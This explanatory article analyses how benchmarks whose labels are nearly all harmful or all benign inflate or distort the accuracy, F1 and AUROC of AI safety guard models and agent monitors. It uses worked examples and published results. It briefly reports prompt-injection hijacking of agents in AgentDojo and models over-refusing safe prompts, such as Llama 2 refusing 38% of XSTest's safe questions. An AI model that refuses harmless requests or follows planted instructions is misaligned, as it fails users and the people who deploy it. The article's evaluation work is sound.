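# Near-constant labels in AI safety benchmarks: what they do to accuracy, F1 and AUROC

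## What do the common scores measure, and when are labels near-constant?

Companies that run language models use detectors to catch harmful material. A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A monitor reads an AI agent's actions and flags suspicious ones, and a probe does a similar job using the model's internal activations. Researchers test a detector on items labeled harmful or benign and summarize the results as a score, usually accuracy, F1 or AUROC. All three scores need enough items of both kinds, but in many AI safety test sets nearly every item is labeled harmful, or nearly every item is labeled benign. Such labels are called near-constant, and a detector that gives the same answer every time can score very well on them.

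A milder version of the problem occurs even when the labels split almost evenly. In the R-Judge benchmark, a language model reads stored records of AI agents at work and judges each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with a policy of always answering "unsafe". Of the benchmark's 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, and the policy gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the models score lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five can tell unsafe records from safe ones to some degree.

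OpenAI's o3-mini correctly clears 97% of the benign records and gets an F1 of 0.702, which is 0.012 better than using no judgement at all. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B clears only 4% of the benign records, but its F1, calculated from the rates that Wang and colleagues report, is also roughly 0.7. A model that almost never raises a false alarm therefore gets about the same F1 as one that almost always does.

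### The scores and their formulas

A detector either flags an item or passes it. The positive class is the class it has to flag, which in safety work usually means the harmful items. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) and *CHILLGuard* (2026), on a guard model for Chinese, both treat "unsafe" as positive. The confusion matrix counts the items in each of the four combinations of the detector's decision and the true label.

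| | Harmful item | Benign item |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Passed | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) point out in *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* that the layout of a confusion matrix varies between authors, so it helps to check which way round a published one runs. The set contains P = TP + FN harmful items and N = FP + TN benign ones. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the set that is harmful, π = P / (P + N).

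| Score | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | The share of harmful items that the detector flags. |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | The share of benign items that the detector flags. |
| Specificity | TN / (FP + TN) = 1 − FPR | The share of benign items that the detector passes. |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | The share of flagged items that are harmful. |
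| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | The share of all items on which the decision matches the label. |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | The harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. |
| Macro-F1 | ½ × [2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)] | The plain mean of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for benign items. |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × (recall + specificity) | The mean of the detector's success rates on the two classes. |
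| AUROC | (W + ½T) / (P × N) | The probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one, ties counting half. |

In the AUROC formula, W is the number of harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful item has the higher score, and T is the number of tied pairs.

F1 omits true negatives (TN), so benign items affect it only through false positives. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails on reasoning models, describes F1 as a reliable indicator of whether the guardrail judges safety correctly, which is too generous given the results on R-Judge. *CHILLGuard* prefers F1 because accuracy can mislead on imbalanced safety data. That is a fair criticism of accuracy, but F1 also depends on the mix of items, as the algebra below shows. F1 also changes if an evaluator makes "benign" the positive class, whereas accuracy and balanced accuracy stay the same.

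Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro-F1". The version in the table averages the F1 of the two classes. The other averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5, and readers can't tell which one a paper reports unless it gives the formula.

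All the scores in the table except AUROC describe a single set of yes-or-no decisions. Most detectors produce a number for each item, such as a probability of harm, and flag the item if the number reaches a threshold t. Lowering t catches more harmful items but also flags more benign ones. As t falls from the top of its range to the bottom, the point (FPR(t), TPR(t)) moves from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. This path is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and an AUROC of 1 means that every harmful item scores higher than every benign one. If a detector gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the AUROC formula reduces to balanced accuracy.

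### Two test sets and two detectors

This example uses two test sets of 1,000 prompts each. The mostly harmful set has 980 harmful prompts and 20 benign ones, and the mirrored set has 20 harmful prompts and 980 benign ones. Detector A flags every prompt. Detector B flags 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign prompts in both sets. Only B's output carries information about the prompt. The detectors' confusion matrices are as follows.

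| Test set | Detector | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmful | A | 980 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Mostly harmful | B | 882 | 98 | 2 | 18 |
| Mirrored | A | 20 | 0 | 980 | 0 |
| Mirrored | B | 18 | 2 | 98 | 882 |

The counts for B are exactly what its rates lead one to expect. A real run would scatter around them.

Dividing the harmful counts (TP and FN) by 49 and multiplying the benign counts (FP and TN) by 49 turns B's matrix on the mostly harmful set into its matrix on the mirrored set. Opitz calls this kind of rescaling prevalence scaling and uses it to test which measures depend on the mix of classes. Recall and FPR don't change, because each divides one count by the total of its own class. Balanced accuracy doesn't change either, because it is calculated from those two rates.

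Precision has harmful items and benign items in the same fraction, so it has to move. Written with the base rate, the formulas are:

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR]

F1 = 2π·TPR / [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR + π]

B has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 on both sets, which differ only in π. On the mostly harmful set, where π is 0.98, B raises 884 alarms, and 2 of them are false. On the mirrored set, where π is 0.02, it raises 116, and 98 of them are false. The size of the test set doesn't appear in either formula, so with a base rate of 0.02, B would have the same expected share of false alarms on a million prompts as on a thousand. Accuracy also depends on π, since it equals π·TPR + (1 − π)·specificity.

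The uncertainty in a measured false-positive rate, by contrast, depends on the number of benign items and not on the share, π. If a detector's true false-positive rate is FPR and the test set has N benign items, the measured rate has a standard error of √[FPR(1 − FPR) / N]. For B, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point on the mirrored set, which has 980 benign prompts, and 6.7 points on the mostly harmful set, which has 20.

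A standard error of 6.7 points is large for a rate of 10%. If an evaluator repeatedly drew 20 fresh benign prompts and ran B on each batch, B would flag none of them in about 12% of batches, giving a measured false-positive rate of 0%. In about 13% of batches, it would flag four or more, giving a measured rate of 20% or higher. The 980 harmful prompts don't reduce this error, because only benign prompts can produce false positives. The small number of benign prompts also makes AUROC imprecise, since every pair it counts includes one.

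Lovell and colleagues argue that, in evaluating a detector, the absolute number of items in a class matters more than its number relative to the other class. One of their cases is a classifier for the purity of cocaine samples, which was tested on 26 positive and 8 negative samples and missed no positives. The observed recall is 100%, but a Bayesian model with a uniform prior leaves any recall from about 0.8 to 1.0 plausible on further samples. Halving the width of such a range takes about four times as many items. Switching to a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, such as the balanced accuracy recommended for imbalanced data, won't narrow it. Similarly, multiplying B's 20 benign prompts by 49 gives a count of 980, but the evidence still comes from 20 prompts.

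### Absent, too few, or a small share

People use the word "imbalanced" for at least three situations, and what fixes one of them can be useless for another.

If a single-class set contains only harmful items, the false-positive rate is 0/0, AUROC has no pairs to count, and precision is 1 for any detector that flags anything. If it contains only benign items, recall is undefined. No measure can fix this, because the set contains no evidence about how the detector treats the missing class. The evaluator can report the rate for the class that is present or find items of the other class.

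Both example sets have a class that is present but too small to estimate much from. This is harder to spot than an absent class because every formula still returns a number. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (2023) uses the term absolute rarity for a minority class with few samples, and relative rarity for one that is merely small next to the other classes. How many samples are enough depends on the claim. Twenty benign prompts are enough to reveal the problem with detector A, which flags all of them, but far too few to show that a detector rarely raises false alarms for ordinary users. Even with no false alarms on 20 prompts, a true false-positive rate of up to 14% remains compatible with the result at the 95% level. Only adding more items from the rare class would make these estimates more precise.

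A class can also be a small share of a very large set. If 1,000 of 50,000 prompts are benign, the benign share is 2%, as in the mostly harmful set, but the standard error on B's false-positive rate (FPR) falls from 6.7 points to just under 1. Recall and FPR are then both reliable. Precision, accuracy and F1 still reflect a set in which 98% of prompts are harmful. Recomputing them for a different base rate takes a line of arithmetic and no new data.

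The share alone doesn't determine which of these situations a set is in. *TWGuard* (2026), on a guard model for Taiwanese usage, describes a data pool that keeps the natural mix of content, 7.2% of it unsafe. A random sample of 200 items from such a pool would have about 14 unsafe ones, too few for a useful estimate of recall, while a sample of 20,000 would have about 1,440, which is enough. Harmful content is uncommon in that setting, so a test set meant to resemble it should have a low share too.

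No fixed share separates ordinary imbalance from near-constant labels. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent records, has 400 unsafe records and 136 safe ones, so it is imbalanced, but neither class is nearly absent. With 136 safe records, a false-positive rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. To check the effect of the imbalance, *HINTBench* rescored the models on the safe records and a random sample of 136 unsafe ones, and repeated this with five random seeds. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same. This check was possible because there were 136 safe records to match. On the mostly harmful set, the same procedure would discard 960 harmful prompts and leave 20 of each kind. The false-positive rate would be as uncertain as before, and recall would become just as uncertain.

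## How do safety benchmarks end up with almost one class?

Near-constant labels usually arise in one of three ways. Designers may collect only harmful items, or only harmless ones, because their test needs nothing else. The label may describe what a model did, so nearly every item gets the same label if the model is very safe. Or the items may come from real traffic, where harm is rare. In each case, the benchmark can work for its original purpose and still be a poor test of a detector.

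### Sets built to test a model

Attack-only sets test whether a language model complies with harmful requests. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected requests for behavior that breaks laws or widely held norms, from cybercrime to chemical weapons, and used them to compare ways of attacking a model. Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases on which the model carries out the harmful behavior. Every test case is harmful, and only the model's reply varies. Leaving out benign requests doesn't affect the rate, because it is calculated only from harmful ones.

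For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues wrote prompts that nearly every model should refuse, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. They meant the set as a quick first check and warn that a model with no unsafe replies may still be unsafe. For *S-Eval* (2024), Yuan, Chen and colleagues trained one language model to write risky prompts and another to judge the replies. Their pipeline discards prompts that turn out to be harmless, then rewrites each remaining one with ten jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

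A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a test made only of harmful requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues point out in *XSTest* (2023) that such a model would be harmless but useless. They wrote safe questions that merely sound dangerous, for example about killing a Python process. Since a model that complies with everything gets a perfect score on these, they added unsafe counterparts that differ by a few words, such as killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions. A Mistral model without safety instructions fully refused under 1% of them, but it complied with more of the unsafe requests than any other model tested.

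Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* to provide a much larger set of safe prompts. Randomly sampled ordinary prompts produce very few refusals, and newer models could already answer almost all of the safe questions in XSTest, so Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still look suspicious. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. The benchmark also includes some toxic prompts to expose models that answer indiscriminately.

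| Set | Source | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | What it measures in a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | 510 | 0 | How often attacks succeed |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Vidgen and colleagues | 100 | 0 | Unsafe replies to blatant requests |
| S-Eval | Yuan and colleagues | 220,000 | 0 | Unsafe replies, with and without jailbreaks |
| OR-Bench | Cui and colleagues | 600 | 80,000 | Refusal of safe prompts that look harmful |
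| XSTest | Röttger and colleagues | 200 | 250 | Refusal of safe prompts that look harmful |

OR-Bench has 80,000 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones. The harmful prompts are only 0.7% of the total, but 600 is enough to estimate recall to within a few percentage points. An evaluator who uses only the safe prompts has a single-class set.

The benign labels in OR-Bench contain some errors. Cui and colleagues estimate that the vote passes 96% of safe prompts and 16% of toxic ones. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic, 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. They put the actual share of toxic prompts below 10%, so a set of 80,000 would contain at most about 1,450 toxic prompts. A perfect guard model would flag them all, and the scoring would count each one as a false alarm.

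### The same sets as tests of a detector

When an evaluator tests a guard model on these prompts, each prompt's label becomes the correct answer for the guard's verdict. In an attack-only set, that answer is always "harmful".

*AEGIS* (2024), which presents guard models fine-tuned from Meta's Llama Guard, explains this change of purpose. It describes SimpleSafetyTests as a check on whether a model follows dangerous prompts, and states that a good guard should therefore recognize close to 100% of them as harmful. The original Llama Guard failed to flag 5 of the 20 prompts (25%) on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. This is useful evidence of missed harm, but a guard that flagged every input would score 100% on the benchmark.

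The practice continues in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026), which tests guards on five sets of prompts, including SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, and reports F1 for all of them. The paper credits its protocol to *WildGuard* (2024), which tested a guard on ten public benchmarks.

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compare 35 guards, including their own, on 19 groups of benchmarks. They rightly report only recall for the seven groups that have no benign items. They then rank the guards by the geometric mean of all 19 scores, seven of which would be perfect for a guard that flagged everything.

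Oblakov and colleagues' own guard missed only 4 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. Across the whole suite, it flagged 27% of benign items. They tell readers to weigh recall on attack-only sets against false alarms, and they disclose that at least 27% of the Russian injections overlap with the guard's training data.

Benign-only sets have the opposite weakness, because a guard that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. *Exstill* (2026) reports how often several guards flag prompts from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Llama Guard 4 has the lowest rate, at 6.8%, which makes it look like the best of the group. But on English benchmarks with harmful items, it scores 13 to 15 F1 points lower than a guard a third of its size.

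The researchers who built the attack-only sets used examples of both classes when they tested detectors. Mazeika and colleagues needed a classifier to decide whether an attack had succeeded. They tested candidates on replies that refuse at first and then comply, on random benign paragraphs, and on replies that carry out an unrelated harmful behavior. The classifier should answer "no" for the last two. Vidgen and colleagues tested five safety filters on 3,000 replies to their prompts. Human annotators had labeled 608 of the replies unsafe and 2,392 safe. Even with both classes present, the mix affects accuracy. Labeling every reply safe would be right 80% of the time, while the widely used Perspective API was right 72% of the time.

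### Labels that depend on the model

When a detector checks a model's replies or an agent's actions, both the labels and the base rate depend on how the particular model being checked behaves.

Vidgen and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 15 models, without a system prompt, and the number of unsafe replies varied widely. Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 gave none, GPT-4 gave 1, Vicuna gave 24 and Dolly v2 gave 69. A detector test made from Llama 2's replies would contain only benign items, while one made from Dolly's would be mostly harmful. Adding a system prompt that emphasized safety lowered the average share of unsafe replies from 25% to 16%, and for one model, Wizard-Mega, from 50% to 15%. These models are from 2023, so the individual rates are out of date, but the share of unsafe replies still depends on the model.

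AIMS's *HarmBench* entry, a larger collection maintained at Stanford, covers the replies of 81 models to 400 HarmBench requests. A classifier judged each reply safe or unsafe, and one model received the same label on all 400. The requests went to the models directly, whereas the original HarmBench evaluation wraps them in 16 kinds of attack. The base rate therefore depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the model.

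With agents, researchers must also decide what to do with attacks that fail. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, web pages and other material that an agent reads. They counted a run as compromised if the attacker's goal was achieved, and as benign if there was no attack. After they removed runs with fewer than two tool calls, 2,294 compromised and 392 benign runs remained, so 85.4% of the set was positive.

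Another 4,987 runs contained a failed attack, and Abbasi and colleagues scored these runs separately. Counting them as negatives would have made the positive share 30%. Both choices are reasonable, depending on whether the detector has to find attempted attacks or only successful ones, but they produce very different test sets from the same recordings.

GPT-4o also accounts for 81.3% of the compromised runs, or about 1,865, while the other four models together account for about 430. Some of this gap may reflect how many runs each model contributed. The imbalance is a confound for any detector that can recognize GPT-4o's typical behavior.

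Of the runs, 7,281 contained an attack, and 32% of the attacks succeeded. If only 1% had succeeded, there would have been about 73 compromised runs. As agents become more resistant to attack, researchers therefore get fewer positive items for testing a monitor. Synthetic records avoid this problem because the designer decides how many attacks succeed. AgentDrift, a benchmark of generated agent records that Abbasi and colleagues also use, has 5,536 successful attacks among 12,536 records, or 44%.

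When a test set has few harmful replies, a small number of changed predictions can shift its scores a lot. Oblakov and colleagues ran the same guard in two software setups. One of their test sets has 945 replies, of which 6.5% are harmful. Their error rates imply 61 harmful replies and 884 benign ones. On this set, the second setup produced 15 more false alarms and 1 more miss than the first, and precision fell from 0.689 to 0.568. On a set of 2,756 harmful and 3,599 benign requests, the second setup produced 25 more false alarms and 15 fewer misses, but precision, calculated from the counts, fell only from 0.835 to 0.829.

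### Samples of real traffic

Researchers sample real traffic because invented prompts and older datasets can differ from what users write. Most earlier work on toxicity used social media posts, so Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the *ToxicChat* benchmark from real queries to an open-source chatbot. Models trained on the older data did poorly on these queries.

Realistic samples contain little harmful content. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations with several chatbots, automated moderation flags 2.9% of user messages as toxic. The same paper cites comparable figures of 6.05% for WildChat and 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, two other large collections of real conversations. The unsafe share is only slightly higher in the pool behind TWGuard, at 7.2%.

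If 2.9% of messages are toxic, an evaluator would have to label about 6,900 messages to find 200 toxic ones. Finding 200 examples of one particular kind of harm would require labeling many more. These rates are uncertain because they come from detectors that make errors. *ShareChat* reports substantially different results from two such detectors, OpenAI's moderation service and the Detoxify classifier.

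Evaluators can reduce the labeling work by adding attacks or picking out suspicious messages. This gives them enough harmful items, but the share of harmful items in the test set reflects their choices and no longer estimates the share in traffic.

### The mix in evaluations of agent monitors

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations to see how they handle this choice. The evaluations cover detectors that look for attacks or other anomalies in the records of AI agents. In eight of them, attacks or anomalies make up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the test sets that contain both classes. Of the other three, one scores the two classes separately, one works at the level of single prompts, and one reports no quantitative results.

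None of the eleven varied the share to see how the results would change. Four gave a threshold-free measure, such as AUROC or a full curve. The rest reported results at a single threshold or gave no numbers, so a reader can't tell how the detector would behave at a stricter setting. Their F1 scores are also hard to compare, because a detector that flagged everything would score 0.28 on the set with 16.5% attacks and 0.93 on the one with 86.3%.

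Most of these test sets don't have near-constant labels, and several are close to an even split. The clearest single-class case is in the Trajectory Guard paper, which also tests its detector on outside data containing only anomalies and reports only recall there. The larger concern is how far the class balance in these test sets is from real use. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small share of an organization's sessions, and they test their own detectors at attack rates of 1% to 10%. That expectation is plausible, but they have no measured rate from deployed agents to support it.

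Abbasi and colleagues found the eleven works in their audit through targeted searches up to September 2026, without a registered systematic-review protocol, and they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant detectors. They also excluded guardrail benchmarks, so their figures don't measure how common single-class sets are in tests of guard models.

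## What happens to accuracy and F1 when nearly every label is the same?

If nearly every item in a test set is harmful, a detector that flags everything has an accuracy and F1 close to 1. If nearly every item is benign, a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy close to 1, while F1 can be low even for a detector that works well. An evaluator can calculate the scores of these two detectors from the base rate alone.

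### What a constant answer scores

When a detector flags everything, every harmful item becomes a true positive and every benign item a false positive. As shares of the whole set, TP is π, FP is 1 − π, and FN and TN are both 0. The accuracy is therefore π, and the other two scores are:

F1 = 2π / [2π + (1 − π)] = 2π / (1 + π)

macro-F1 = ½ × [2π / (1 + π) + 0] = π / (1 + π)

A detector that flags every item gets all the benign items wrong, so its F1 for the benign class is 0. If π is the share of items labelled positive, a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 1 − π, an F1 of 0 and a macro-F1 of (1 − π) / (2 − π). The best accuracy a detector can get without reading the items is the larger of π and 1 − π.

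| Harmful share (π) | Best constant accuracy | F1, flag everything | Macro-F1, flag everything | Macro-F1, flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.495 |
| 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.474 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.474 | 0.091 |
| 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.020 |

The bottom row describes the mostly harmful set from the earlier example, which has 980 harmful prompts and 20 benign ones. Detector A, which flags every prompt, has an accuracy of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.990. Detector B, which flags 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones, has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.946. Accuracy and F1 both rank A first, even though it is uninformative. Macro-F1 ranks B first, at 0.606 against 0.495, because B has an F1 of 0.265 on the benign class and A has 0.

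B could improve a lot and still have a lower F1 than A. If a detector never raises a false alarm and has recall R, its F1 is 2R / (1 + R), which is higher than A's 2π / (1 + π) only if R is higher than π. On the mostly harmful set, this detector would have to miss fewer than 20 of the 980 harmful prompts to beat A.

On the mirrored set, which has 20 harmful prompts and 980 benign ones, B has the same error rates and the same accuracy, 0.90, but its F1 falls to 0.265. Flagging everything now gets an F1 of 0.039 and flagging nothing gets 0, so F1 sensibly ranks B above both. Accuracy still ranks a constant answer above B, because flagging nothing gets 0.98.

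Swapping the positive class has the same effect as swapping the sets. Suppose an evaluator scores B on the mostly harmful set with "benign" as the positive class. The 18 benign prompts that B passed become true positives, the 98 harmful prompts it missed become false positives, and the 2 benign prompts it flagged become false negatives. F1 is then 36 / (36 + 98 + 2), which is again 0.265, although B's decisions have not changed.

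In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) describe this asymmetry as well known and note that the two versions of the score can differ by any amount. They also show how strongly the base rate limits the useful range of F1. Scores on a rare class can run from nearly 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect predictions, but even guessing scores high on a common class. On the mostly harmful set, F1 runs only from 0.990 for a constant answer to 1 for perfect predictions.

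### An example near an even split

The formula also explains the high baseline on R-Judge, the benchmark of agent records. Wang and colleagues counted 301 unsafe and 270 benign records in the released files, so always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 of 602/872, or 0.690. R-Judge's own documentation gives a total of 569 records, two fewer than they counted.

o3-mini is barely above this baseline because its recall, R, is barely above π. The model raises almost no false alarms, and to beat the constant answer, a detector that raises none needs a recall above π, which is 0.527 here. o3-mini's balanced accuracy of 0.76 implies a recall of about 0.55. Its F1 is 1.2 points above the baseline, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the sampling error of a model's F1 on R-Judge is typically 1.8 points.

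The next table shows six of the models. Specificity, balanced accuracy and o3-mini's F1 come from the audit. Recall and the other F1 values are approxim ​ations calculated from specificity and balanced accuracy.

| Model | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
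| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Llama-3.1-8B has a much higher F1 than Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4.1-nano, even though it labels almost every record unsafe and the other two are better at telling the classes apart. Their F1 is lower because they miss more than half of the unsafe records, and their correct decisions on benign records do little to raise it. A developer who needs high recall might still reject both, but would have no reason to choose Llama either, since labeling every record unsafe would serve the same purpose without a model.

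The choice of score also affects whether more knowledgeable models appear to judge agent records better. Wang and colleagues compared the R-Judge results with performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. MMLU performance has a rank correlation of 0.76 with F1 but only 0.16 with specificity, the share of benign records judged correctly.

### Choosing a threshold by F1

Developers also use F1 to set a detector's threshold, and on a mostly harmful set this pushes them towards flagging everything. Lipton and colleagues worked out which threshold gives the highest F1. If scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are harmful and likewise for every other score, that threshold is half of the highest F1 the detector can reach.

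A short argument shows why. Suppose the set has P harmful items and the detector has flagged M items so far, of which TP are harmful. Since 2TP + FP + FN equals P + M, its F1 is 2TP / (P + M). Flagging one more item, with a probability s of being harmful, adds s to the expected number of true positives and 1 to M:

new F1 = 2(TP + s) / (P + M + 1)

This is higher than the old F1 exactly when s is greater than TP / (P + M), which is half the old F1. F1 therefore rises as the detector flags items from the highest score down, until the next score is no higher than half the current F1.

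The proof by Lipton and colleagues uses a thin slice of the score range instead of a single item. They hold all other decisions fixed and compare the F1 when the slice is flagged with the F1 when it is passed. This version also covers uncalibrated scores. The detector should flag a slice if its ratio of harmful to benign items is at least F1 / (2 − F1), where F1 is the best value the detector can reach.

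They then consider a detector that gives every item the same score and so has no information. If it flags c of the n items, it can expect cπ true positives, and its expected F1 is:

expected F1 = 2cπ / (nπ + c)

Raising c increases the numerator in proportion, but it increases the denominator by a smaller proportion because nπ is fixed. The expected F1 therefore keeps rising until the detector flags everything (c = n), at which point it equals 2π / (1 + π). This holds at every base rate above zero. Even if 2% of items are harmful, an uninformative detector maximizes its expected F1 by flagging every item.

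The rule can also lead a detector with real information to flag every prompt. On the mostly harmful set, B passes 116 prompts, of which 98 (84%) are harmful. The rule's threshold, half of an F1, can never exceed 0.5, so B should flag these prompts too, which makes its output identical to A's. On the mirrored set, B passes 884 prompts, of which 2 are harmful, and under the rule it should still pass them. The best decision about a prompt therefore depends on the rest of the test set.

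Lipton and colleagues give a starker example, in which an item has a 10% chance of being positive. If that is the highest probability in its batch, maximizing F1 means flagging the item. But in a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance of being positive, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so maximizing F1 means not flagging it.

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag anything with a probability of harm above 1/11, whatever else is in the batch. Maximizing F1 sets the tradeoff differently. With the threshold at half the best F1, the detector accepts (2 − F1) / F1 false alarms for each additional attack it catches, which is about 5.7 if the best F1 is 0.3 and about 1.2 if it is 0.9. This ratio depends on how well the detector performs, and isn't chosen based on the consequences of each error.

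Their case study uses a system that labels biomedical articles by subject. It chooses from 26,853 labels, most of which apply to few articles, and is scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. If the system loses the features that predict a rare label, the threshold that maximizes macro-F1 makes it assign that label frequently. Guard models that sort harmful content into categories face the same risk if developers tune a separate threshold for each category.

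### From F1 to recall on all-harmful sets

Since precision is always 1 on a set with only harmful items, F1 depends on recall alone:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), which gives R = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.667 means that the detector missed half of the harmful items. Near the top of the scale, each 0.01 drop in F1 means that it missed about another 2% of them. F1 and recall rank detectors in the same order, but differences in F1 are smaller than differences in recall when F1 is above about 0.59 and larger when it is lower.

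*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides many F1 scores to convert, covering 21 models on several benchmarks. The paper presents guards that write out their reasoning before a verdict. Two of its test sets, the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests and 239 prompts from HarmBench, contain only harmful requests. The published HarmBench scores are consistent with this. Each of the 20 available scores equals 2k / (k + 239), after rounding, for some whole number of caught prompts, k, which would be very unlikely if false alarms on benign prompts had entered the calculation.

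*GuardReasoner* covers models up to early 2025. *HaloGuard 1.0*, a technical report from July 2026, reports scores for newer guards on the same two benchmarks, and its HarmBench scores are also consistent with a set of 239 prompts.

| Guard | Scores from | F1 on HarmBench (%) | Prompts caught, of 239 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Liu and colleagues | 9.60 | 12 | 5% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | *HaloGuard 1.0* | 57.3 | 96 | 40% |
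| ShieldGemma 9B | Liu and colleagues | 67.96 | 123 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | Liu and colleagues | 82.27 | 167 | 70% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Liu and colleagues | 91.86 | 203 | 85% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Liu and colleagues | 96.31 | 222 | 93% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Liu and colleagues | 98.94 | 234 | 98% |
| HaloGuard 4B | *HaloGuard 1.0* | 99.2 | 235 | 98% |

Google's ShieldGemma 27B missed 143 of the 239 prompts, or 60%, although its F1 of 57.3 could suggest that it gets slightly more than half of its decisions right. On SimpleSafetyTests, whose requests are meant to be blatant, it missed 27 of 100 prompts and still had an F1 of 84.4. *GuardReasoner* reports an F1 of 63.0 there for OpenAI's moderation service, which means it missed 54. Some of these misses may come from differences in policy, because a guard built to catch hate speech is not instructed to flag a request for help with fraud.

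GuardReasoner's smallest version missed 17 HarmBench prompts, and its largest missed 36. Because the set has no benign prompts, the smaller model could be better at recognizing harm or just more likely to flag any prompt. Liu and colleagues' other results suggest the second explanation. On ToxicChat, which has many benign messages, the larger model scores 78.79 and the smaller one 72.43.

The best guards now score almost the same on these benchmarks. In the *HaloGuard 1.0* comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen caught 233 of the 239 HarmBench prompts, WildGuard 234, HaloGuard 4B 235, and two versions of Qwen3Guard caught all of them. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests still count as much in the guards' average scores as benchmarks that contain both classes.

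### Macro-F1 when a class is absent

Macro-F1 revealed detector A's weakness because it includes the F1 for benign items, which is 2TN / (2TN + FN + FP). When a benchmark has no benign items, TN and FP are both 0. If the detector then misses even one harmful item, the benign F1 is 0 and macro-F1 is half of the F1 for harmful items. If it misses none, the benign F1 is 0/0, so macro-F1 depends on the convention used for that case.

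| Caught, of 100 harmful prompts | F1, harmful class | Macro-F1 if 0/0 counts as 0 | Macro-F1 if 0/0 counts as 1 or drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 99 | 0.995 | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| 50 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

One missed prompt cuts the score from 1.000 to 0.497 under the convention in the last column. Many evaluators calculate these scores with scikit-learn, a Python library whose zero_division setting controls undefined values. In its 2025 releases, the default returned 0 with a warning, and users could choose 1 or exclude the undefined value from the average. Another default matters more for a perfect detector. The library averages only over classes that occur in the labels or the predictions, unless the user lists the classes. A guard that catches all 100 prompts never predicts "benign", so the average covers only one class and the score is 1. One miss adds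 "benign" to the predictions and therefore to the average, and the score drops to 0.497. An evaluator who uses macro-F1 therefore has to choose both settings and publish them.

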